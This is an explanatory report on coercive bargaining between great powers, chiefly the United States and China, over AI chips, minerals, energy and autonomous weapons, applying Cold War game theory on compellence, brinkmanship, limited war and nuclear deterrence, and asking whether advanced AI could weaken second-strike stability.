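# Coercive bargaining between great powers over AI: can it stay short of open war?

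## What would count as coercive bargaining without open war?

Coercive bargaining is the use of threats to win concessions or restraint from a rival. States have long bargained this way over territory, trade and nuclear arms. In the 2020s the great powers, above all the United States and China, began to do so over the advanced chips that artificial intelligence depends on, the minerals that go into them, the energy that runs them, and weapons that AI can steer. Judging whether these threats can settle into a lasting pattern, in which each side extracts something from the other and neither starts an open war, requires both facts about chips and mines and older theory, most of it from the Cold War and after.

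Compute is the processing capacity, chiefly advanced chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI. A state with more of it can build more capable systems and run more copies of them for intelligence analysis, weapons design or ordinary industry. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and guidance systems. Each of these supplies is a chokepoint because one state or a few firms control it and others cannot quickly replace it. Energy matters because a large data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, so a country short of power stations may own chips it cannot run. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They let a state field more force than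 its pilots and soldiers could provide alone, and they can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links.

### Force, coercion and blackmail

The study of coercion builds on a distinction that the American economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) between taking what you want and making someone give it to you. Taking something by brute force requires a state to use its strength and to be stronger than the enemy where they fight. Coercion changes what a rival does by threatening harm that the rival can avoid by complying, so it depends on what the rival values and fears. It works best when the threat never has to be carried out. A standoff of mutual threats is possible because two states can each hurt the other, even though they cannot both overpower each other.

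The same act can be coercion or brute force, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example is the German offensive at Verdun in 1916. It was brute force if the aim was to remove French infantry as a military obstacle, and coercion if the aim was to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, so that France would sue for peace. A ban on chip sales is likewise coercive if the seller would lift it in return for a concession. If the seller means to keep the rival's AI industry small whatever the rival does, the ban is closer to brute force, and the rival gains nothing by conceding. Governments often want both at once, or contain factions that want different things, so the target has to guess which purpose will prevail.

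Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence is meant to stop a rival from starting something. Compellence is meant to make a rival act, stop or give something up. Schelling introduced the word in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, because English had no word for it. A driver who parks across a road practises deterrence, since the next driver must decide whether to crash. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way has a harder job, because he must be going too fast to stop and the car's owner must see this in time to move it.

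Compellence is therefore difficult in several ways. A demand needs a deadline, because otherwise the rival can delay indefinitely. It also needs a stopping point, because "go back" doesn't specify how far. The threatener often has to begin the harm before the rival moves, so it must be able to withstand the effects on itself until the pressure works. Complying is also more humiliating than being deterred, because a state that withdraws under threat visibly gives in, while one that never attacked can say it never meant to. For example, warning a rival not to blockade Taiwan is deterrence, while demanding that it lift an export ban already in force is compellence.

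Deterrence and compellence both require an assurance that a rival who complies will escape the threatened harm. In deterrence, the threatener keeps that promise every day that the rival stays back and is not attacked. In compellence, a rival told to retreat a mile has only the threatener's word that it won't be told to retreat another.

Much coercive bargaining can also be called blackmail. Daniel Ellsberg, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, treated blackmail and deterrence as the same art in a 1959 lecture. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, which makes most threats less believable. The threatener can make a threat more believable by binding itself in advance to carry it out, by staking something it would lose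 if it backed down, or by seeming a little mad.

The everyday distinction between blackmail and defense is still worth keeping. A state that threatens to fight if attacked is mostly describing what it would do anyway. A blackmailer threatens harm that it would have no reason to inflict except to extract a concession. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes the payoffs. The threatener does best if the victim gives in, but giving in leaves the victim worse off than if the threatener had done nothing. Carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off than dropping it.

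Whether a threat counts as blackmail then depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose a country has sold refined minerals to a rival for twenty years and now threatens to stop unless the rival changes its chip rules. This is blackmail if continued sales are the normal state of affairs, but if every state may sell to whom it likes, the country has only set its terms for further sales. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on a site about risks of extreme suffering, notes that the payoff structure is the same in both cases: one party gives the other something in return for not acting, and both end up better off than in the worst case. Two governments in such a dispute will usually start from different baselines, and each will accuse the other of blackmail.

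A charge of coercion is more plausible when a state links separate issues. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined two states negotiating tariffs on cheese and automobiles, where one threatens to change a third tariff purely to punish the other. The threat works only if the state making it can get it onto the agenda, so a negotiator whose instructions cover only cheese and automobiles has some protection.

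### The target's choice

A target can find a threat entirely believable and still refuse. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), trace the decision to two estimates: how likely the challenger is to carry out its threat if the target resists, and how likely it is to show restraint if the target complies. A simple inequality captures the logic. The target complies when

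(chance of harm if it refuses − chance of harm if it complies) × harm > cost of the demand.

Suppose the target would lose 10 from the threatened harm and 4 from meeting the demand. It puts the chance of harm at 60% if it refuses and 30% if it complies. Its expected loss is 6 if it refuses and 7 if it complies (4 from meeting the demand plus an expected 3 from the harm), so it refuses. The threat was credible enough, because the target would have complied, and lost only 4, if it had been sure that complying would prevent the harm. Small changes in these figures can change the result.

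| Case | Chance of harm if it refuses | Chance of harm if it complies | Harm | Harm avoided by complying | Decision at a cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 10 | 3 | Refuses |
| Better assurance | 60% | 10% | 10 | 5 | Complies |
| Firmer threat, same assurance | 80% | 30% | 10 | 5 | Complies |
| Firmer threat, weaker assurance | 80% | 50% | 10 | 3 | Refuses |
| Greater harm | 60% | 30% | 20 | 6 | Complies |

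The fourth case is the most troublesome. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that steps that make a coercer's threat more believable tend to make its assurance less believable, which he calls the assurance dilemma. For example, a coercer that gathers allies and passes sanctions laws looks more serious but less able to call off the punishment. Threatening greater harm can secure compliance even when assurance is poor, as in the last case, but a threat can be so large that the target stops believing it. If doubling the harm to 20 cut the chance of punishment for refusal to 40%, complying would reduce the expected harm by only 2, and the target would refuse.

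What the target would lose by complying can also change. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Taiwan's government held, but could not accept leaving it under duress. Schelling drew a general point from this remark, that pressure makes the target want to comply more but also makes being seen to comply more damaging. A coercer who tries to raise only the left side of the inequality may therefore raise the right side too.

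### Settlements that both sides prefer to war

The compliance condition covers one demand and one threat. A second piece of theory concerns which divisions of a disputed prize both sides would accept instead of fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), by the political scientist Robert Powell, sets out a one-period model in which states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. B offers A a share, and A can accept it, turn it down or go to war. War eliminates one side. A wins everything with probability *p*, B wins everything with probability 1 − *p*, and the fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize whoever wins. War is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B.

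Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that war would destroy 20% of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A prefers any share above 0.48 to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.32, so A's share must be below 0.68. The bargaining range is the set of divisions between 0.48 and 0.68, all of which both sides prefer to war. Its width always equals *d*, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy (here 0.2), because that is what the two sides save by not fighting.

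If A holds only 0.3 when the game begins, it is dissatisfied and can credibly threaten war. B does best to offer 0.48 and keep 0.52, which is more than the 0.32 it could expect from fighting. If A already holds 0.5, neither side can credibly threaten war to change the division. Threats of sanctions or sabotage can still shift it within the range that both sides prefer to war, but a demand that left B with less than 0.32 would make war B's better choice. A more destructive war widens the range. If fighting would destroy half the prize, A's share could fall anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, and with nuclear weapons the range could cover almost every possible division. That leaves a great deal of room for coercion short of war. Nuclear-armed rivals use it through brinkmanship, pressing each other by raising the shared risk that events get out of control.

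The range alone does not determine where the two sides will settle. Schelling observed that at any point inside it, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other knows it. A party gains an advantage if it can credibly give up its freedom to concede. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but makes an enforceable bet that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the buyer and seller both bind themselves to incompatible prices, they reach no deal, although both wanted one.

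When war would harm both sides, there is always a range of settlements they both prefer to fighting, so the puzzle is why states ever fight. Powell gives private information and commitment problems as the two main reasons.

Private information means that one side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate. Suppose war still destroys 20%, but B does not know whether A would win with probability 0.5 or 0.7. A would accept 0.40 if it is weak but would need 0.56 if it is strong. Offering 0.56 avoids war in either case and leaves B with 0.44. Offering 0.40 leaves B with 0.60 if A is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.24 to B if A is strong. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A is weak, the low offer is worth 0.456 on average, slightly more than the safe one. B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40% chance of war, even though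 neither side has made a mistake in its reasoning.

In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it, most often because that side is growing stronger and will want to reopen the terms later. Better intelligence about the other side does not help. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which conceded a lot to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted and fought once it was sure. If ignorance were the only cause of war, learning what Hitler wanted should have made peace easier.

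Powell rejects a third cause that some theorists add, prizes that nobody can divide. With the figures above, the two sides could draw lots for the whole prize, giving A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.48 and 0.32 from war. The obstacle is that the loser could refuse to hand the prize over, which is again a commitment problem. This matters for AI because people often describe a decisive lead in it as something that only one state can have.

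### Where open war begins

In this report, open war means sustained, acknowledged combat between the main armed forces of two great powers. Statistical studies often use a threshold of a thousand battle deaths instead, but that count is only available afterwards, so a government cannot use it to make decisions during a crisis.

Three Cold War cases illustrate the parts of the definition. Chinese and American troops fought in Korea from late 1950 until the armistice of 1953. Beijing called its soldiers volunteers, but everyone knew they were Chinese troops, so this was open war. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots in Korea, but Moscow hid this and Washington kept quiet about it, so their fighting does not count as open war. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on the Ussuri River, and both governments acknowledged it publicly. The fighting stayed local and ended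 within months, so it counts as limited clashes, although both states had nuclear weapons and the situation was dangerous.

Sanctions and export controls fall below open war because they involve no fighting. Cyberattacks and sabotage also fall below it, even when they wreck a power grid or a chip factory, as long as the victim does not respond with its main forces. The line depends on who is fighting and how openly, not on how much damage they do.

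Blockade is the hardest case because lawyers have traditionally treated it as an act of war. In Schelling's account, it appeals to a coercer because it works slowly and leaves the next move to the other side. Nobody dies on the first day, and no single event forces a violent reply. In October 1962, after American warnings had failed to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba, President Kennedy put warships around the island and called the operation a quarantine. The Soviet government had about two days to decide whether its freighters would keep sailing toward them. Its public statement accused the United States of piracy, which allowed Moscow to protest without treating the quarantine as war. A blockade can stay short of open war while both sides want it to, but a captain who opens fire could turn it into one within hours.

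Small steps carry a similar risk. Schelling used the term salami tactics for intrusions each too slight to provoke the response a rival has promised. They work because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. But sometimes the rival's threshold for responding is lower than the intruder supposed, and Schelling thought the Korean War may have begun that way.

### Four tests for an equilibrium

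In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A coercive bargaining equilibrium is a settlement of this kind that mutual threats hold in place. It can still involve harm, such as years of sanctions on both sides, as long as each side is holding back something worse. Four tests distinguish this kind of settlement from a temporary lull.

1. Each side withholds harm that it could do.
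2. It does so because it expects harm in return.
3. Neither side would gain by departing from the arrangement on its own.
4. The arrangement survives shocks.

It is fairly easy to check whether a state is withholding harm. A state that has run out of chokepoints to exploit, or never had any, is not showing restraint.

The reason for the restraint is much harder to establish. Pauly points out that coercive success is a counterfactual claim that the target would have acted differently without the threat. Successful deterrence leaves especially little evidence. The Soviet Union never had to agree that NATO kept it out of Western Europe, as Schelling remarked, and no one can be sure that NATO did. The best evidence comes from episodes in which a state announced or began a harmful measure, its rival answered with a threat or a countermeasure, and the first state then drew back without any other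 good reason.

Whether either side gains by breaking an agreement depends on how much it values the future. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities that are worth more than the immediate gain. Suppose a state could gain 3 immediately by breaking a truce over minerals but would lose 1 in every later year. If it values each year at 80% of the one before, the future losses add up to 4 and it keeps the truce. At 70%, they add up to about 2.3 and it breaks the truce. The total is also smaller if the losses will eventually stop. A state that expects to have its own mines and refineries in five years may keep a truce until then while intending to leave it. Such a truce looks just like an equilibrium while it lasts, so an observer can learn more from a state's investment in substitutes than from its declarations.

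Shocks include a change of leader, a military accident, a sudden technical advance, or a crisis elsewhere. Pauly describes a case from August 2023, when Iran agreed to release five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue. Iran freed the prisoners in September, and the money went to Qatar for safekeeping. Then Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again before Iran had drawn on them. Both parties had done what they promised, but the bargain still failed within weeks because of an outside event. A settlement over chips or minerals passes this test only if both sides return to roughly their earlier restraint after such a shock.

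## How do nuclear-armed states coerce each other without all-out war?

Nuclear weapons leave two rivals a very wide bargaining range, but they also make each side's threat of an all-out attack hard to believe. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides have one, a leader who launched an all-out attack over a disputed island would get his own cities destroyed, and his rival knows it. Powell (2003) asks in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* why the two arsenals don't cancel out, leaving neither side able to coerce the other.

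### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling argued that a state can credibly threaten to do something that might start a nuclear war by accident, even though it can't credibly threaten to start one on purpose. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his example of two climbers roped together and arguing near the edge of a crevasse. If one climber threatens to jump, the other won't believe her. But she can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose and she might slip and drag them both down. The climber who can bear less of this danger has a reason to give in.

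In a nuclear crisis, a false alarm in a warning system or an officer who exceeds his orders could set off a war that neither side intended. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. Leaders are another source of chance. Pauly and the political psychologist Rose McDermott point out that people differ in self-control and tolerance of risk, so neither leader can be sure how the other will react under pressure.

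States can practice brinkmanship without being reckless. Powell describes each side as facing a series of terrible choices between giving up and holding on a little longer at slightly greater risk. Both may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more. A writer in War Room, a US Army War College publication, recommends Schelling's approach for deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan, arguing that some uncertainty about what would follow could make American threats more credible.

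RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, notes that brinkmanship depends heavily on the assumption that wars can begin without anyone deciding to start them. If leaders can always stop in time, a threat that leaves something to chance is a bluff. Historians dispute whether even the First World War, the usual example, began this way. Evidence from 1962 gives the theory some support. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, found that senior American officials believed war could come without a deliberate decision, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

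### How much risk a state will run

A simple calculation shows when a state should stand firm. Let *W* be the value of prevailing, *C* the value of conceding and *L* the value of nuclear war, which is very negative. Suppose that standing firm brings war with probability *r* and victory otherwise. It is then worth (1 − *r*)*W* + *rL*, and the state should stand firm if this is more than *C*. Rearranging gives

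*r* < (*W* − *C*) / (*W* − *L*).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the largest chance of war that a state would accept in order to win. The term comes from *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960), which applies the idea to the decision whether to launch a surprise attack. Powell derives the crisis version and calls it resolve. With *W* = 1, *C* = 0.4 and *L* = −10, the critical risk is 0.6/11, or about 5.5%. The critical risk varies greatly with the stakes.

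| Dispute | Prevailing | Conceding | War | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.4 | −10 | 5.5% |
| Conceding costs little | 1 | 0.95 | −10 | 0.5% |
| Conceding would bring down the government | 1 | −5 | −10 | 55% |
| War is ten times worse | 1 | 0.4 | −100 | 0.6% |

Conceding a dispute over export licences would probably do either government little harm, so neither would accept much nuclear danger to win it, and nuclear weapons provide little leverage in it. A government fighting for its survival would accept far more danger. Powell concludes that even a small nuclear arsenal will generally deter the United States from trying to overthrow the regime that owns it, because the regime cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing it.

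If both sides knew each other's critical risk, there would be no crises. A state that would tolerate a 3% chance of war could not outlast one that would tolerate 5.5%, so it would concede before either had run any risk. Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The highest bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the loser was willing to bear before quitting, so a state that expects to lose does best not to bid.

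Crises happen when each side thinks it may be more determined than the other. Even then, a state should quit well before it reaches its critical risk, the highest risk of disaster it would accept rather than back down, because holding on longer raises its chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In one of Powell's examples, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%. The danger is greatest when it is least clear which side is more determined, and it falls when one side plainly is.

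This helps explain why the Cold War became calmer after 1962. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Powell quotes, argues that the crises over Berlin and Cuba had shown both sides how far they could go. Washington and Beijing have had no comparable crises over AI, so each knows less than the Cold War rivals did about how much risk the other would run.

### Keeping a war limited

Nuclear powers can also fight while holding back most of their strength. *Kargil* (2009), an article in an Indian military journal, lists three kinds of limit on such a war: on its aims, on its area or duration, and on the weapons used. Robert Osgood, an early theorist of limited war, thought the aims mattered most. A state that wants a strip of territory can stop after taking it, but one that wants to remove the enemy's government gives that enemy little reason for restraint.

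Enemies seldom negotiate such limits openly. Schelling (1980), in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains how they can still reach them. He asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if the two could not communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon, whose only special merit was that each person expected the other to think of it. Such an answer is now called a focal point. In war, a river, an old border or a complete ban on a type of weapon can serve the same purpose. A ban on all nuclear weapons is a clear limit, whereas two sides that agreed to use "only a few small ones" might have different ideas of few and small.

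The Korean War shows that rivals can keep a war from growing through tacit limits, even during very heavy fighting. American aircraft generally stayed south of the Yalu River, the border with China, although Chinese forces had bases just beyond it. Communist aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan, and neither side used nuclear weapons. These limits lasted until the armistice of 1953. But the war is poor evidence that nuclear danger will stop rivals from starting a war, because it was itself an open war that killed more than 36,000 Americans and at least 180,000 Chinese soldiers, and China had no nuclear weapons at the time.

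Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, set out a more detailed scheme in *On Escalation* (1965). His ladder has 44 rungs, from a crisis staged mostly for show up to what he called spasm war, in which each side fires everything it has. Several thresholds divide the ladder, including one between the last non-nuclear rung and the first local use of nuclear weapons. Kahn put a worldwide embargo or blockade on that last non-nuclear rung, above a large conventional war, so economic pressure can rank high on the ladder.

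A state has an advantage if it would win at one rung of the escalation ladder and its rival dares not climb higher. Strategists call this escalation dominance. But the losing state can still raise the risk of nuclear war for both sides. The ladder is also useful only if leaders know which rung they are on and the enemy would divide the ladder into the same rungs.

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conventional one. During the Cold War, the West responded by linking the conventional and nuclear levels of conflict, so that a conventional attack in Europe would carry a real danger of nuclear war. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) notes that supporters of this policy spoke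 of "coupling" and avoided the word "destabilize", though the purpose was to make the nuclear level less stable.

The usual test case is the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, both of which had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following spring, Indian forces found that Pakistani troops, whom Pakistan described as local militants, had occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India attacked the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft but ordered its forces not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure, having gained nothing.

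Trager notes that Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly disagree about whether the nuclear tests prompted the incursion or it happened despite them. This case alone can't settle the question, since Pakistan had also fought over Kashmir before it had nuclear weapons. India's restraint is easier to link to nuclear danger. *Risking Nuclear Escalation*, a study for the Association of the United States Army, compares Kargil with the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969. It finds that spreading a war to new places is more destabilising than fighting harder in the same place, which supports India's decision to limit where it fought. It also expects military commanders to press for escalation, so such limits need political leaders who can overrule them. India and Pakistan fought again in 2025 and used drones.

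### Using more force or less

Armies played almost no part in early models of brinkmanship, which treated a crisis as a contest of nerve. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off that leaders have faced in real crises. Sending a larger force improves the odds of winning on the ground but makes the fighting more likely to get out of control.

Suppose a state values winning a local war at 1, losing it at 0 and nuclear war at −10. A small force wins half the time and carries a 1% chance of nuclear war, so sending it is worth 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 10, or about 0.40. A large force wins 80% of the time and carries a 3% chance of nuclear war, so sending it is worth about 0.48, and the state should send the large force. If the large force carried a 6% chance of nuclear war, sending it would be worth only 0.15, and the state should send the small one.

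Powell finds that when this trade-off is sharper, intense fighting becomes rarer but smaller clashes become more common. This is close to Snyder's paradox, but Snyder thought small wars came from confidence that nobody would use nuclear weapons, while in Powell's model states fight smaller wars because they fear somebody might. Powell also finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more determined side.

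More force doesn't always mean more nuclear risk, however. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that the risk depends mainly on how long a war lasts. Evenly matched armies fight for longer and give accidents more time to happen, while an overwhelming force may finish quickly. In his model, if the defender has probability *p* of winning a conventional war, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

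*np*(1 − *p*) / [*np*(1 − *p*) + *α*],

where *n* measures how accident-prone the situation is and *α* how quickly conventional fighting ends. With *n* = 0.1 and *α* = 0.25, the chance is about 9% when the sides are equal but only 3.5% when one side is 90% likely to win. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly, with 30,000 troops around Budapest, when the crisis might have drawn in the West. He reads India's forceful action in Kashmir in 2019 in the same way. Powell's model explains the restraint at Kargil better than it explains either of these cases.

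In Schram's model, nuclear danger can also weaken a defender. To deter an attack, the defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect fighting to cost more than the prize is worth. Nuclear danger makes both sides less willing to fight, so it deters the challenger but also makes the defender less likely to resist. Suppose the prize is worth *v* to each side, fighting costs each of them *k* per unit of time, counting nuclear risk, and *α* is 1. The defender will fight if its chance of winning is at least 1 − *v*/*k*, and the challenger will hold back if the defender's chance is at least *v*/*k*.

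For a prize worth 5 and losses from fighting of 8, the defender needs a 63% chance of winning to deter the challenger. If greater nuclear danger raises the losses to 9, the defender needs only 56%. For a prize worth 2, the same increase raises the required chance from 75% to 78%, because the obstacle to deterrence is now the defender's own reluctance to fight. Schram suggests that nuclear danger therefore made West Germany easier to defend but would have made the United States less willing to fight in Vietnam. A power that relies on nuclear danger to protect something of secondary value may mostly discourage itself from fighting.

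*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a nuclear-armed state can coerce another if, among other things, it has a conventional option that would achieve its military purpose without escalating to a level it wants to avoid. This gives states a reason to want precise weapons, though an attacker can still misjudge its rival's threshold for escalation.

### Why AI may leave the nuclear limit in place

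These theories all assume that both sides can retaliate, and advanced AI might change that. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that no single model fits every nuclear crisis. It distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how much a state could gain by using nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders have little control |
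|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from using nuclear weapons first | Stability-instability | Brinkmanship |
| Much to gain from using them first | Staircase | Firestorm |

In a "staircase" crisis, leaders deliberately climb Kahn's escalation ladder. In a "firestorm" crisis, each side has reason to strike first and neither can control events. AI could make a crisis more like a firestorm if it made nuclear forces easier to destroy and also sped up decisions.

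The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will make nuclear forces easy enough to destroy in a first strike. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons turned intense conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches into auctions. Strength and skill decide a wrestling match, but a state that is losing on the battlefield can still outbid its enemy by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet American superiority has neither stopped its nuclear programme nor made the country safe to invade. Fearon thinks a huge economic lead or swarms of AI-controlled drones would not change this unless artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI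 that matches people at most cognitive tasks, made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. He extends the argument to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at those tasks.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to do their jobs without a serious failure. Even with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, an attacker would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under realistic conditions, so Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could give a trustworthy estimate of the attack's chances.

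The defender can also make the attack harder by building decoys, moving its launchers at random, or putting missile submarines in large inland lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Cyberattacks on its command network might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the network recovered. The defender can disconnect vital systems from outside networks and protect its orders with random codes that sender and receiver both keep on paper.

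Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. An attacker could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. It could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. Russia's Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, is already partly a response to American missile defences. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of officers and leaders, although in that case nuclear forces would not be the worst problem.

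In *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of computation. He examines sensor fusion, the task of combining reports from satellites, radars and other sensors into one picture of where the enemy's weapons are. The system must decide which reports refer to the same object, which are errors and which come from decoys. Even if two sensors each detect only 20 objects, there are more than two billion billion ways to pair up their reports. As Fearon summarises Geist's argument, missing information and complexity together make the problem intractable for any computer, possibly including a quantum computer.

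That conclusion may be too strong. A problem that can't be solved exactly in every case can still have good approximate solutions in most, and software routinely handles such problems. Geist's argument is more convincing when an opponent is trying to create difficult cases. Karadeniz's (2025) review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that a state would use to confuse its enemy about what is happening on the battlefield. With such systems, better AI would help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching.

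### How AI could still weaken deterrence

The strongest argument on the other side is that AI could make even an imperfect first strike attractive. It could improve several capabilities at once, such as tracking mobile launchers, detecting submarines, disrupting communications and intercepting missiles. Suppose an attack destroyed 95% of 200 missiles and defences stopped 80% of the rest. Two would still get through, which would be a catastrophe, but a leader convinced that war had become unavoidable might prefer that to being hit by 200.

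Ellsberg's original use of critical risk shows why this matters. Let *N* be the value of no nuclear war, *F* the value of striking first and *S* the value of being struck first. If the chance that the enemy will attack is *q*, waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*N* + *qS*. It is better than striking as long as

*q* < (*N* − *F*) / (*N* − *S*).

With *N* = 0, *F* = −60 and *S* = −100, a state should wait unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60% likely. If AI reduced the damage from retaliation so that *F* rose to −10, the threshold would fall to 10%, and an ambiguous radar signal might be enough to justify striking first. The rival could work this out too, so it would have more reason to fear an attack and to strike first itself. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and Ellsberg thought it mattered most when both sides' thresholds were low.

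Fearon accepts part of this argument. He writes that AGI could improve a first strike against forces arranged as they are today, and that efforts to restore secure retaliation might be dangerous as well as costly. He thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a severe crisis. His reassurance depends on countermeasures arriving in time. A state needs years to build submarines and redesign a command network, while a rival's software might improve in months. States with small arsenals would be the most exposed. But the rival would also need time to build the sensors and weapons required to act on the software's results.

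A partly effective missile defence could be more dangerous than one that fails. Powell's 2003 model assumes that defence reduces the damage a state would suffer in a nuclear war, which raises the state's critical risk. In the earlier example, a defence that removed 80% of the expected damage would raise it from 5.5% to 20%. The state would then push harder in a crisis. If its rival had clearly been more determined before, the balance of resolve would become less clear and the chance of nuclear war would rise. Powell finds that the defence must be almost flawless to make an attack less likely than it would be with no defence. A state with an imperfect defence would take more risks even if it didn't overestimate how well the system worked.

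Mistaken beliefs add to the danger. Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. It might also consider attacking the rival's AI projects before they mature. Fearon's point about testing applies to both sides, since neither can prove whether the attacker's AI would find every submarine. Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, considers the period before AGI arrives especially dangerous because neither side will know how far the other has got.

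Fear of losing its nuclear weapons can also change how a state uses AI in its own forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear-armed states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could escalate a conflict at machine speed. A state that expects to lose its weapons within minutes has a reason to let machines warn, decide or even launch faster than people can. Its rival would then face a greater danger of accidental war, even if that rival had never planned an attack.

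Ellsberg's remedy from 1960 still applies. He favoured weapons that could survive an attack without greatly improving their owner's ability to strike first, such as missiles on submarines. He opposed putting unprotected American missiles in Europe because they would be useful in a first strike but easy for the Soviet Union to destroy, which would give each side more reason to attack first.

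## How often do coercive threats succeed?

Theories of brinkmanship and limited war explain how a threat could work, but not how often threats succeed. Political scientists have tried to measure this by counting past threats. Compellence is easier to count than deterrence because successful deterrence leaves little evidence. Sechser's (2011) *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* lists 210 episodes in which a state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 87 of them (41.4%).

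Sechser includes a case only if the demand concerns something that has already happened. Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning that American troops should not enter North Korea doesn't count, because they had not yet done so. Threats between states already at war don't count either, nor do vague demands. Sechser also separates what a target conceded from what the challenger later took. The 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait is therefore a failure, even though the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out.

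Sechser cites two studies of threats meant to protect an ally. Paul Huth found that these worked about 59% of the time, and Vesna Danilovic found a rate of 50% among great powers. Compellent threats succeeded less often, which fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence. Sechser calls this conclusion tentative, because states may make the two kinds of threat in quite different circumstances. Dziubinski's *Compellence* (2004) found that the success of compellence fell rapidly after the Second World War and stayed low until 2001, although states attempted it as often as before.

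Military strength didn't seem to help. Challengers succeeded 36% of the time when they spent more on their armed forces than their targets did, and 60% of the time when they spent less. Sechser argues that a target has more reason to stand firm against a powerful challenger, because it has its reputation to protect. Another possible explanation is that weak states make demands only when they expect to get their way.

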